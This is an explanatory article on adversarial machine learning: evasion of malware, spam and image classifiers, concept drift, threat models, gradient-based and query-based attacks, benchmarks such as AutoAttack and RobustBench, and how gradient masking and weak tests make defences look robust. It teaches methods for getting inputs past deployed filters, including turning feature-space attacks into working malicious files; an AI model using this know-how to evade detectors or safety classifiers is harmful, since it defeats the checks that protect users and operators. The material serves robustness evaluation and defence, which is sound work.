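# Robustness testing and drift detection: finding the inputs that evade deployed models

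## What is an evasion blind spot, and how do evaluators look for one?

Robustness testing and drift detection are two ways to find where a machine-learning model fails when people have a reason to make it fail. Most of these models are filters. They separate spam from legitimate email, malware from harmless software, and fraud from ordinary card payments, and more recently they screen prompts sent to chatbots. Every such filter has opponents who benefit when it errs and who can keep changing what they send until it does. An evasion blind spot is a set of inputs that would get past the filter and that its owner has not yet found.

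### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A filter of this kind is a classifier, a program that computes numbers from an input (its features, such as the size of a file or the words in a message) and uses them to predict a class. A classifier running on live inputs is called a deployed classifier. Most classifiers output a score, and the operator picks a decision threshold above which the score counts as a detection. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security* (2020) describes the email filter SpamBayes, which has two thresholds and labels messages that score between them "unsure" instead of spam or legitimate.

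Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. Evaluators measure this tradeoff with two rates. The true positive rate, or detection rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Neither rate is very informative alone, since a filter that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

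Take a malware filter that scans 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1% are malicious. It has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A day's work looks like this:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Harmless files | 990 | 989,010 | 990,000 |

The 1% is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are malicious, and it strongly affects how many of the alarms are correct. Here about 91% are. If only 0.1% of the files were malware, the same filter would catch 950 malicious files and raise 999 false alarms, so more than half its alarms would be wrong. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give another example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. With one malicious input for every 100 harmless ones, a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate produces 100 false alarms for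 every 99 hits.

The example filter is good by public standards. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) released *EMBER2024*, a benchmark of 3.2 million files with a reference classifier that detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false positive rate. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) still cites that figure. On the traffic above, a 1% rate would mean 9,900 false alarms a day, more than the number of malicious files the classifier would catch. Joyce and colleagues note that many malware detection tasks need a rate below 0.1%.

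### Evasion, poisoning and ordinary error

Evasion means changing an input so that a deployed model misjudges it while the input still does what the attacker wants. Overwriting a malicious program with zeros could get it past a malware filter, but this wouldn't count as evasion because the program would no longer work. Attackers can evade a model without using any mathematics. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a case involving a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 evasive ones, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

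Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing. One attack on SpamBayes used messages that raised the spam score of every word in a dictionary once the filter had trained on them. When a model is retrained on live traffic, the two are harder to distinguish, because a file that evades the filter today can enter next month's training data with the label "harmless".

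Many of the 500 misses in the example may involve neither, and may just be ordinary errors that nobody planned. Ordinary errors recur at about the rate a test measured, as long as the inputs stay the same. Evasion may not stay at the measured rate, because an attacker who finds one alteration that works can apply it to every file he sends. The 500 misses can then become several thousand overnight, even if the filter hasn't changed.

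How bad this could get depends on the attacker, so evaluators write down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and how many tries he gets. In a black-box threat model for the malware filter, the attacker might want to get a working program through and be able to alter a file in any way that leaves it working. He might have no access to the training data or the model, and be limited to 200 submissions a day, with a yes or no on each. In a white-box threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its training data. Few real attackers have this, but evaluators assume it to estimate the worst case. These labels are loose, since even a "zero-knowledge" attacker must know roughly which features the model reads, as Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns*. For example, padding a program with code that never runs won't help an attacker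 evade a detector that watches programs while they run.

Early research on evasion focused on spam. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few edits could get a message past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, while keeping the message readable. Spammers misspelled "bad" words and added "good" ones, and in 2005 they began putting the whole text into an image. In 2013 two groups independently found that they could compute effective alterations from the model's gradient, the direction in which small changes to an input move the output fastest. Biggio's group was attacking classifiers used in security tasks. Szegedy's group was trying to understand image-recognition networks, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Much of the later work dates the field to 2014, when Szegedy's discovery drew attention. Biggio and Roli called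 this a misconception in 2017, and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues were still correcting it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

### Three kinds of drift

A filter's inputs also change for reasons unrelated to attackers. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines drift as any change over time in the joint distribution $P(X, y)$, which describes how often each combination of input features $X$ and correct label $y$ occurs. The change can start in three places.

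Drift can start in the inputs, $P(X)$. Suppose a popular compiler gets a new version, and within weeks a third of the harmless files have a layout that the training data lacked. Each file is as harmful or harmless as it was before, so the correct boundary between the classes doesn't change. Lu and colleagues mention the name "virtual drift" for this. The name somewhat understates the risk, because the boundary the model learned may be badly wrong where the new files fall, and nobody had reason to notice while few files fell there.

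Drift can start in the class shares, $P(y)$. A criminal campaign doubles the malicious share from 1% to 2%, but the files within each class look the same as before. The filter now misses 1,000 malicious files a day and raises 980 false alarms. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 91% to 95% and overall accuracy falls from 99.85% to 99.80%, even though the model has not changed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that a drift detector that monitors such measures can sound an alarm when only the class shares have shifted.

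It can also start with a change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P(y \mid X)$. Suppose companies use a remote-control program to repair staff computers, but attackers then adopt it and come to account for most new copies in circulation. A file with the same features as last year's should now be labeled malicious instead of benign.

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) observes that a change in any one of these distributions brings a change in at least one other. In the campaign example, $P(X)$ also changes because malicious-looking files have become more common. A borderline file is also more likely to be malicious than it was before.

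Attackers also cause drift. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, note that this drift affects only the malicious class, depends on which model the defender has deployed, and is intended to make that model fail. Drift caused by a new compiler version, by contrast, isn't directed at the model's weaknesses.

### Average error, worst error and later error

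Evaluators could use at least three quantities to judge whether a filter "works". Let $f(x)$ be the filter's verdict on file $x$, and let $A(x)$ be the set of files an attacker could make from $x$ under the threat model, including $x$ itself. Let $P_0$ be the distribution that the test set comes from, and let $P_t$ be the distribution of files at a later date $t$.

$$E_{\text{average}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_0}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

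$$E_{\text{worst}} = \Pr_{x\sim P_0,\ x\ \text{malicious}}\,[\,\text{some } x'\in A(x)\ \text{has}\ f(x')=\text{harmless}\,]$$

$$E_{\text{later}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

The average error is the share of test files that the filter gets wrong, 0.149% in the running example. The worst error is the share of malicious files for which at least one of the attacker's alterations evades the filter. The later error is the average error measured on files from a later day.

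A model with a low average error can still have a very high worst-case error. If a free packing tool turned every malicious file into a miss, the worst-case error would be 100% as soon as attackers could get the tool, but the average would not change until they began to use it. Neural networks have a similar weakness. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 1.54% of the test images. They then searched for a slight alteration of each training image that would change the network's answer, and found one every time, with an average distortion of 0.065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Larger random noise, at 0.1, caused no errors on the same images. They described low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits, which is why a test set, being a sample,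 rarely reveals them.

A low worst error doesn't guarantee a low average error either. A filter that blocks every file has a worst error of zero and an average error of 99%. A low worst error does guarantee that a filter misses few unaltered malicious files from the same period, but it doesn't limit false alarms.

The other two errors don't constrain the later error, because both describe files from $P_0$. Suppose a new family of malware, written from scratch, supplies 3,000 of the day's 10,000 malicious files, and the filter misses all of them. Misses rise from 500 to 3,350. The old test set contains no such file, and no permitted alteration of last year's malware produces one. A low later error also doesn't show that the model works well in general. If the base rate fell to 0.1%, the example filter's overall error would drop from 0.149% to about 0.105% only because there was less malware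 to miss.

A detector can have a low later error and still have a very high worst error. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that periodically realigns its representations of old and new files to stay accurate as malware changes. A white-box attack that altered the model's numeric inputs succeeded 100% of the time, while a black-box attack that rewrote actual program files and kept them working succeeded 13% of the time. The 100% figure should be given less weight because the altered numbers may not correspond to any real program, a problem the 13% figure doesn't have. Li and colleagues then trained versions of the detector to resist one attack or the other, and each version remained vulnerable to the attack it had not been trained on. A worst error measured under one threat model is therefore little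 guide to the worst error under another.

### Where the blind spots are

A blind spot is a set of inputs that an attacker can produce, that the model gets wrong, and that neither tests nor monitoring have revealed. Once somebody reports the packing tool, the model may still miss files packed with it, but they are no longer a blind spot because the defender knows about them. Filters are prone to blind spots because misses are harder to notice than false alarms. Some of the 990 people affected by false alarms complain, while the 500 misses look at the time like the 989,010 harmless files that the filter correctly let through.

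To test robustness, an evaluator takes malicious files that the filter catches, alters them within the limits of the threat model, and looks for versions that pass, ideally before any attacker has sent one. The test covers only the alterations the evaluator thought of and the number of tries the budget allows, so the share of files that evade the filter is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy worked on 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the model's nonlinearity. According to Biggio and Roli, that attack was suited to linear models, and when Šrndić and Laskov later tried a gradient attack, they found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

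A drift detector compares the inputs a deployed model receives with reference data, and raises an alarm or picks out individual files for inspection when they differ from it. This doesn't require guessing the attacker's methods, but it can't start until the attack has arrived, and evasive files that resemble ordinary traffic are hard to detect. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) investigates evasion and poisoning attacks on the detectors themselves.

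Evaluators sometimes find many former blind spots at once. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all passed as clean on first submission, and that at least five unrelated products flagged on a rescan a month or more later. On a summary score of precision against detection rate, where 1 is perfect, the benchmark's own classifier fell from 0.9971 on its ordinary test set to 0.5722 on the challenge set. Those scores exaggerate the difference, because malware makes up half of the ordinary test set but only about 2% of the mix used for the challenge test. A fairer measure, which doesn't depend on that proportion, is the chance that a random malicious file gets a lower score than a random harmless one. It rose from 0.3% to 4.6%, roughly fifteenfold. The files' age can hardly explain the whole rise, since they come from all 64 weeks of collection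 and the training data cover 52 of them. The files had evaded other companies' products, and there is no sign that anyone built them to evade this classifier, so different detectors' blind spots seem to overlap a good deal.

Even this set includes only evasive malware that was eventually detected. Joyce and colleagues labelled a file harmless if no product flagged it on the rescan, so malware that still evaded all 70 products went into the benchmark as harmless, and a classifier that misses it is scored as correct.

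## How does a robustness test search for inputs that evade a model?

In a robustness test, evaluators create the evasive inputs themselves, so they don't depend on someone first recognising evasive malware. They set the threat model, define the allowed changes, search for the one that most degrades the model's performance, check that the result is a real evasion, and report how often this worked.

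### Setting the limits

Evaluators first state the threat model, because a failed attack means little until the reader knows what the attacker was allowed to do. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) say an evaluator should state whether the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, its training algorithm and data, and any random values it uses while running. If the weights are secret, the evaluator should also state whether the attacker can query the model and what kind of output it returns. They think a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also has evaluators assume that the attacker knows how the defence works.

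The evaluator then defines the allowed changes. For images, this is nearly always a limit on the distance between the original and changed inputs. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single number in the input, the $\ell_2$ norm the straight-line length of the whole change, the $\ell_1$ norm the sum of the absolute changes, and the $\ell_0$ norm how many numbers changed. A small limit approximates the requirement that the image look the same to a person. For a program, the natural rule would be to allow any change that leaves it working, but none of these distances measures that.

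### A linear example

Suppose a malware filter is a linear model with three features and weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$, and flags any file with a score above zero. A malicious file scores 0.3. The attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1, so he moves each one in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, decreasing the first and third features and increasing the second.

$$0.3 - 0.1\,(|2| + |-1| + |0.5|) = 0.3 - 0.35 = -0.05$$

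The file now evades the filter. No other allowed change lowers the score further, so the search takes only one step for a linear model. The same calculation gives the limit on the change per feature at which evasion becomes possible, which is $0.3/3.5$, or about 0.086.

The answer depends heavily on which changes are allowed. If 0.1 were a limit on the straight-line length of the change, the largest possible drop would be about 0.23, and the filter would still flag the file. If the attacker could only increase features, as when he can add code to a program but not remove it, only the second feature would help him, and the score could fall only to 0.2.

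Random changes work far less well than this calculation. A change drawn uniformly from the allowed ones gets the file past the filter on average once in 384 tries. The gap between random and computed changes widens quickly with more features. With 1,000 features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, the worst allowed change moves the score by 100, while a typical random one moves it by about 1.8. This is one reason a model can classify inputs correctly despite random noise and still fail on a much smaller computed change.

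### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network the best direction changes as the input changes, so one step isn't enough. Projected gradient descent (PGD) treats the network as linear for a short step, then recalculates the direction from the new position. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for testing image classifiers:

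$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x^t$ is the altered version after $t$ steps. The loss $L$ measures how far the model's output is from the correct label $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each feature, how fast the loss would rise if that feature increased slightly. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign, so every feature with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount, the step size $\alpha$. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if it has strayed outside. (The attack climbs the loss. The "descent" is on the loss with its sign reversed.)

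With a step size of 0.04, PGD solves the linear example in three steps. The score falls from 0.3 to 0.16 and then to 0.02. The third step would move each feature 0.12 from its starting value, so the projection cuts this back to 0.1 and the score ends at −0.05. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack, takes a single large step instead. This works as well as PGD on a linear model but usually less well on a network.

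PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though an input with higher loss exists elsewhere in the allowed set. Evaluators restart it from random allowed points to reduce this risk. Mądry and colleagues did this 100,000 times for each of five images, and the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, still classified 46% of test images correctly under attack.

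The conjecture is less reliable for other models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model assigns the right answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. A developer could cause this by accident, since multiplying all of a model's raw outputs by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but can make it look robust. In one published CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and Croce and Hein estimated its robustness much more accurately by dividing the outputs by a constant before running the same attack.

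Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step twice the size of the limit. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. They also proposed a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{h_1 - h_3}$$

In this formula, $c$ is the raw output for the correct class, $r$ is the highest output for any other class, and $h_1$ and $h_3$ are the highest and third-highest outputs overall. Multiplying every output by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. A malware filter with only two classes has no third output, so its evaluators can't use this loss as it stands, but they can attack the raw score directly.

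### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can't see the weights may still be able to send inputs and read the scores. In the linear example, he could raise the first feature by 0.01, see the score go from 0.30 to 0.32, and conclude that its weight is 2. With four queries, one for the original file and one for each feature, he would learn everything a white-box attacker knows. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so the same method would need 3,073 queries for a single gradient. Practical attacks use fewer queries. Square Attack, for example, changes randomly placed square patches of an image and keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to an error.

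Many filters return only a verdict. An attacker can work with this by starting from an input that passes and moving it towards the malicious one he wants to send. If each query halves the interval in which the verdict flips, ten queries shrink it to less than a thousandth of the original distance between the two inputs. He then tries small sideways moves along the boundary between passing and blocked inputs, looking for a passing input that is closer to his target.

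Such attacks send a series of similar queries, which a defender can watch for. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) models this as a game in which attacker and defender take turns with incomplete information. The paper concludes that a defence has to adapt to deter label-only attacks, and that the attacker then has to adapt how he picks queries. An evaluator who runs only a fixed attack may therefore overrate a filter that monitors queries.

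A query limit can greatly slow an attack. A common setting for Square Attack is 5,000 queries per image. The earlier example of a black-box threat model limited the attacker to 200 submissions a day, so making that many queries for one file would take 25 days.

Transfer attacks need far fewer queries to the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, runs PGD on the substitute, whose gradients are all available, and sends only the resulting input to the target. This works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes. Mądry and colleagues found transfer attacks weaker than direct ones. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept over 64% accuracy against transferred and other black-box attacks, compared with 46% against white-box PGD.

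That order is expected because the white-box attacker can do everything the others can. When a transfer or query attack does better, the gradient search has probably failed, and the model only looked robust. The 2019 checklist also includes checks that attacks with many steps beat attacks with one, and that accuracy drops to the level of random guessing when the evaluator allows very large changes. If either check fails, the attack is probably faulty.

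### From feature vectors to working files

In an image classifier the features are the pixels, so an altered vector is an altered picture. A malware filter computes its features from a file, so PGD on those features returns a list of numbers, and the attacker still needs a file that produces them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call the set of real files, pages or messages the problem space and the set of vectors the feature space. Getting from a vector back to a file is the inverse feature-mapping problem. Many files can share one vector, and some vectors match no file. For example, PGD might return a vector describing a program that imports 11.4 functions, or one that contacts the internet without any of the code needed to do so.

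Even a change that the attacker can make tends to bring others with it. If he inserts a function call, he also has to insert valid parameters and whatever libraries the call depends on. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the altered file as

$$\varphi(\mathbf{T}(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta$$

where $z$ is the original file, $\mathbf{T}$ is the sequence of edits, $\varphi$ computes the features, $x$ is the original vector, $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker wanted, and $\eta$ is the side effects. In the linear example, suppose he adds code to raise the second feature by 0.1, which should lower the score by 0.1. If the same code also raises the first feature by 0.06, the score rises by 0.12 and the file ends at 0.32, slightly more suspicious than before.

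They argue that anyone designing a realistic attack should spell out four conditions:

- The available transformations are the edits that the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code without removing any.
- The altered file has to preserve the behaviour the attacker cares about. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so in practice the evaluator runs both through a set of tests.
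- The file should be plausible to a person who inspects it. This is hard to automate and may take a study with human experts.
- The alteration has to survive preprocessing, meaning any step without machine learning that could undo it, such as compressing an image or stripping out code that never runs.

Several earlier attacks on Android malware detectors did not fully meet these requirements. One added entries to an app's list of requested permissions, but a defender could remove them by checking for permissions that the app never uses. Many of the apps modified by another attack failed to run properly, possibly because the attack had changed what they did.

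The search also has to change, because the attacker can't follow a gradient through a function like $\varphi$. He can make random edits and build on those that lower the score, or use the gradient in feature space as a rough guide to which edits to try. Pierazzi and colleagues inserted pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones to evade DREBIN, an academic linear detector that records which components an Android app contains. On a dataset of about 170,000 apps, they evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. They assumed the attacker has full knowledge of the detector and considered only defences that don't run the app, so this is close to a worst case for that kind of model.

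They also proved that a working problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the corresponding limits. The reverse holds if the attacker can set every feature to any allowed value, as he can with pixels, but not in general. Success in feature space therefore tends to overstate the danger. But a test that allows only small changes to the feature vector may also miss attacks that are easy to carry out, because a program can change enormously and still run.

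### Scoring the result

The evaluator counts the altered inputs after confirming that they obey the rules and do what the attacker wants. For a malware filter, he should set the decision threshold beforehand and report the false positive rate as well as the evasions, because lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.1 would catch the altered file in the linear example but also cause more false alarms.

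Image researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and that no attack turns into an error with an allowed change. If they run several attacks, an image counts as an error when any one of them succeeds. The attack success rate can be the share of all images that the model gets wrong under attack, including those it already got wrong, or the share of initially correct images that the attack turned into errors. A model with 93.68% accuracy without an attack and 73.71% under one has an attack success rate of 26.3% by the first definition and 21.3% by the second.

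Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack so that evaluators would no longer have to choose and tune their own. It runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss; Auto-PGD with a version of the DLR loss that targets each of nine wrong classes in turn; FAB, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error; and Square Attack. They tested it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. They recommended it as a minimal test for new defences.

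RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its main ranking covers CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The maintainers also accept stronger attacks tailored to a particular model, and they rank models by the best known result. In April 2026 the ranking listed 98 defended models. The leader was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024), trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It was still first in the rankings given in the June 2026 paper *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*.

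The second-ranked model, MeanSparse, adds a component to that network. The table also includes a network built around a differential equation (Neural ODE), one that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer (k-Winners-Take-All), and an ordinary network with no defence.

| Rank and model | Accuracy, no attack | Under AutoAttack | Under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
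| 2. MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 16. Neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| 79. Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 94. k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| 99. No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The undefended network is slightly more accurate than the leader on ordinary images but gets nothing right under attack. The score of Mądry and colleagues' model has fallen only about two points from the 46% they originally reported, so PGD was a good test of that model. AutoAttack was a poor test of some others. Evaluators lowered the Neural ODE model's score by seven points by running Auto-PGD on the older network it was built from and trying the resulting images on the newer model. They lowered the k-Winners-Take-All score by eleven points, mostly by restarting Square Attack 30 times. Stronger attacks have changed the scores of most conventional networks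 by a few hundredths of a point, if at all. The large corrections in the table are all for models with an unusual component, and such defences have failed against adaptive attacks before.

On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model on RobustBench had 42.66% robust accuracy in April 2026. This kind of robustness also lowers ordinary accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, and found the robust models 7.59 points less accurate on average when nobody was attacking. The best undefended model of any design reaches 99.50% accuracy without an attack, almost six points above the leader of the robust ranking. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%, but that is its score under AutoAttack alone, and it ranks second when models are scored under the best known attack.

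AutoAttack is also slow. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* that it took about 115 and 177 hours on one graphics processor to test the top two models. Their attack lets the change to the input exceed the limit for part of the search, then reduces it to within the limit by the end. It succeeded more often than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, with roughly 1/38 of the forward passes (runs of the model on an input) and 1/16 of the backward passes (gradient calculations).

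### Weak attacks that look like strong models

A badly programmed attack finds few evasive inputs, so a weak model can look robust. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on nine image classifiers. They limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Limiting steps instead would have favored attacks that use several passes per step.

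They scored each attack by how small its successful changes were, as well as by how often it succeeded. For each limit $\varepsilon$ they plotted the accuracy that the model retained, and measured the area under that curve. The score is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}$$

where $\rho$ is the accuracy without an attack, $A_a$ is the area for attack $a$, and $A_*$ is the area for an ideal attack that takes, for each image, the smallest successful change found by any of the attacks. The curves run up to $\varepsilon_0$, the limit at which the ideal attack leaves no image correctly classified. An attack that matches the ideal everywhere scores 1, and one that finds nothing within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. Since the ideal comes from the attacks in the benchmark, even a score of 1 wouldn't prove that nothing better exists.

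The same attack can score very differently depending on the implementation. With an $\ell_1$ limit on CIFAR-10, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored about 26%. The library's version restarted five times by default instead of once, and used up its budget before trying smaller changes. It still succeeded on 98.8% of images when changes of any size counted, so an evaluator who checked only the success rate would have missed the problem. The original code doesn't always score higher, though. On the larger ImageNet dataset with an $\ell_2$ limit, the original Auto-PGD scored 36.2% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib used the DLR loss.

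These figures are for default settings under one budget, and the toolbox's version might do much better with more passes. But many evaluators run the defaults. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors, including crashes on certain inputs. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues urge practitioners to audit attack code before relying on it.

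In *AUTO-ART*, a broader review drawing on nine sources from 2020 to 2026, Talluri (2026) finds more ways in which tests make models look more robust than they are. Evaluators rely on a fixed set of attacks, compute gradients incorrectly through complicated defences, and run randomised defences too few times. For example, if a randomised filter catches a certain file 80% of the time, it will probably catch the file in a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the file ten times has an 89% chance of getting it through at least once. Talluri didn't compare implementations of the same attack or equalise their budgets, so AttackBench is the better evidence on both.

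Talluri also attacked ten RobustBench models under several norms. Robust accuracy under the worst norm was on average 23.5 points below the $\ell_\infty$ score, and accuracy was consistently lowest under the $\ell_1$ norm. A drop is believable because developers had trained these models against $\ell_\infty$ changes, but its size is harder to interpret. There is no natural way to match an $\ell_1$ limit to an $\ell_\infty$ limit, and a more generous $\ell_1$ limit would have produced a larger drop. The paper's data also need checking, because the paper lists a 2022 model with a robust accuracy of 71.07%, which is the leaderboard score of a different model from 2023.

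AUTO-ART also includes software that screens for misleading gradients before the compute-intensive attacks begin. Its main signal flags a model when the average gradient is large, so it would miss the failure that Croce and Hein described, in which the gradient is close to zero. A second signal, which looks for a large difference between white-box and black-box attacks, can partly make up for this.

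## Why do models that pass robustness tests still get evaded?

When a robustness test finds no evasive inputs, either the model is robust or the test missed them. Bugs and bad default settings in attack code cause some misses, but evaluators whose code works as intended can still miss most of the inputs that evade a model. They may replay a fixed list of old attacks, stop searching too early, follow a useless gradient, attack the model as if it had no defence, or count successes wrongly.

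A static test uses attacks that were fixed in advance, without regard to the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the threat model. If the developer then changes the defence, the evaluator has to adapt the attack again.

### Defences that hide the gradient

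Suppose the developer of the linear malware filter from the last section rounds every feature to the nearest 0.05 before scoring it. A tiny change to a feature now usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent (PGD) never leaves its starting point. The filter looks robust, but if the file's features were already multiples of 0.05, moving each by 0.1 still takes the score from 0.3 to −0.05. The rounding hides which changes lower the score but doesn't stop them from working, a problem called gradient masking. An attacker can get around it by computing the score with the rounding and the gradient without it.

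Athalye, Carlini and Wagner looked for masked gradients in nine image defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed that all nine withstood white-box attacks, but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat models the developers had chosen.

Some of the masking came from rounding and similar steps, and some from randomness. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was unreliable for the next. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws, and accuracy fell to zero. Another defence, PixelDefend, used a generative model to clean up each image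 first. Gradients computed through so many steps tend to shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Athalye's team instead computed the gradient as if the cleaning step returned the image unchanged, and this approximation was good enough to cut accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

Masking can also spoil a defence that works. One defence combined adversarial training, in which a model trains on inputs altered by an attack, with "thermometer encoding", which turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. Its reported accuracy under attack was 80%, but the real figure was at most 30%, compared with 47% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which didn't use the encoding. Masking had weakened the attack used in training, so the model learned to resist only weak attacks. The original results contained a warning. Attack images made on another model cut accuracy to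 67%, further than the white-box attack did, even though a white-box attack should be at least as strong because it has full access to the model.

Mądry's method was one of the two defences that showed no masking, and the attackers couldn't push its accuracy below the claimed figure. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, although it scales poorly to large models and doesn't transfer between threat models.

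### Attacks aimed at the wrong thing

Almost no published image defence had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined from major conferences. Most of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused one that broke an earlier defence without changing it to fit the new one.

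One of the thirteen was k-Winners-Take-All, from the RobustBench table above. Even a tiny change to the image alters which activations the network keeps, and its developers meant this to destroy the gradient. They claimed 50% accuracy under attack for an adversarially trained version, but their attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 steps of PGD, which found evasive images only by chance. They then smoothed the gradient by averaging it over 20,000 small random changes to the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

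A different defence failed because its developers had tested it against attacks with the wrong goal. It added random noise to an input and rejected the input if the model's outputs shifted in an unusual way. PGD makes the model as confident as possible in a wrong answer, and such extreme confidence is unusual, so the defence caught many of these images. Attacks that look for the smallest change leave the image so close to the decision boundary that noise pushes it back across, and the defence caught those too. The developers concluded that altered images in general were detectable. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image from another class and altered their own image until the model's raw outputs for the two matched. The defence detected 17% of these, compared with a claimed detection rate of 71.4%. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it detected none, though it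 still flagged some harmless images by mistake.

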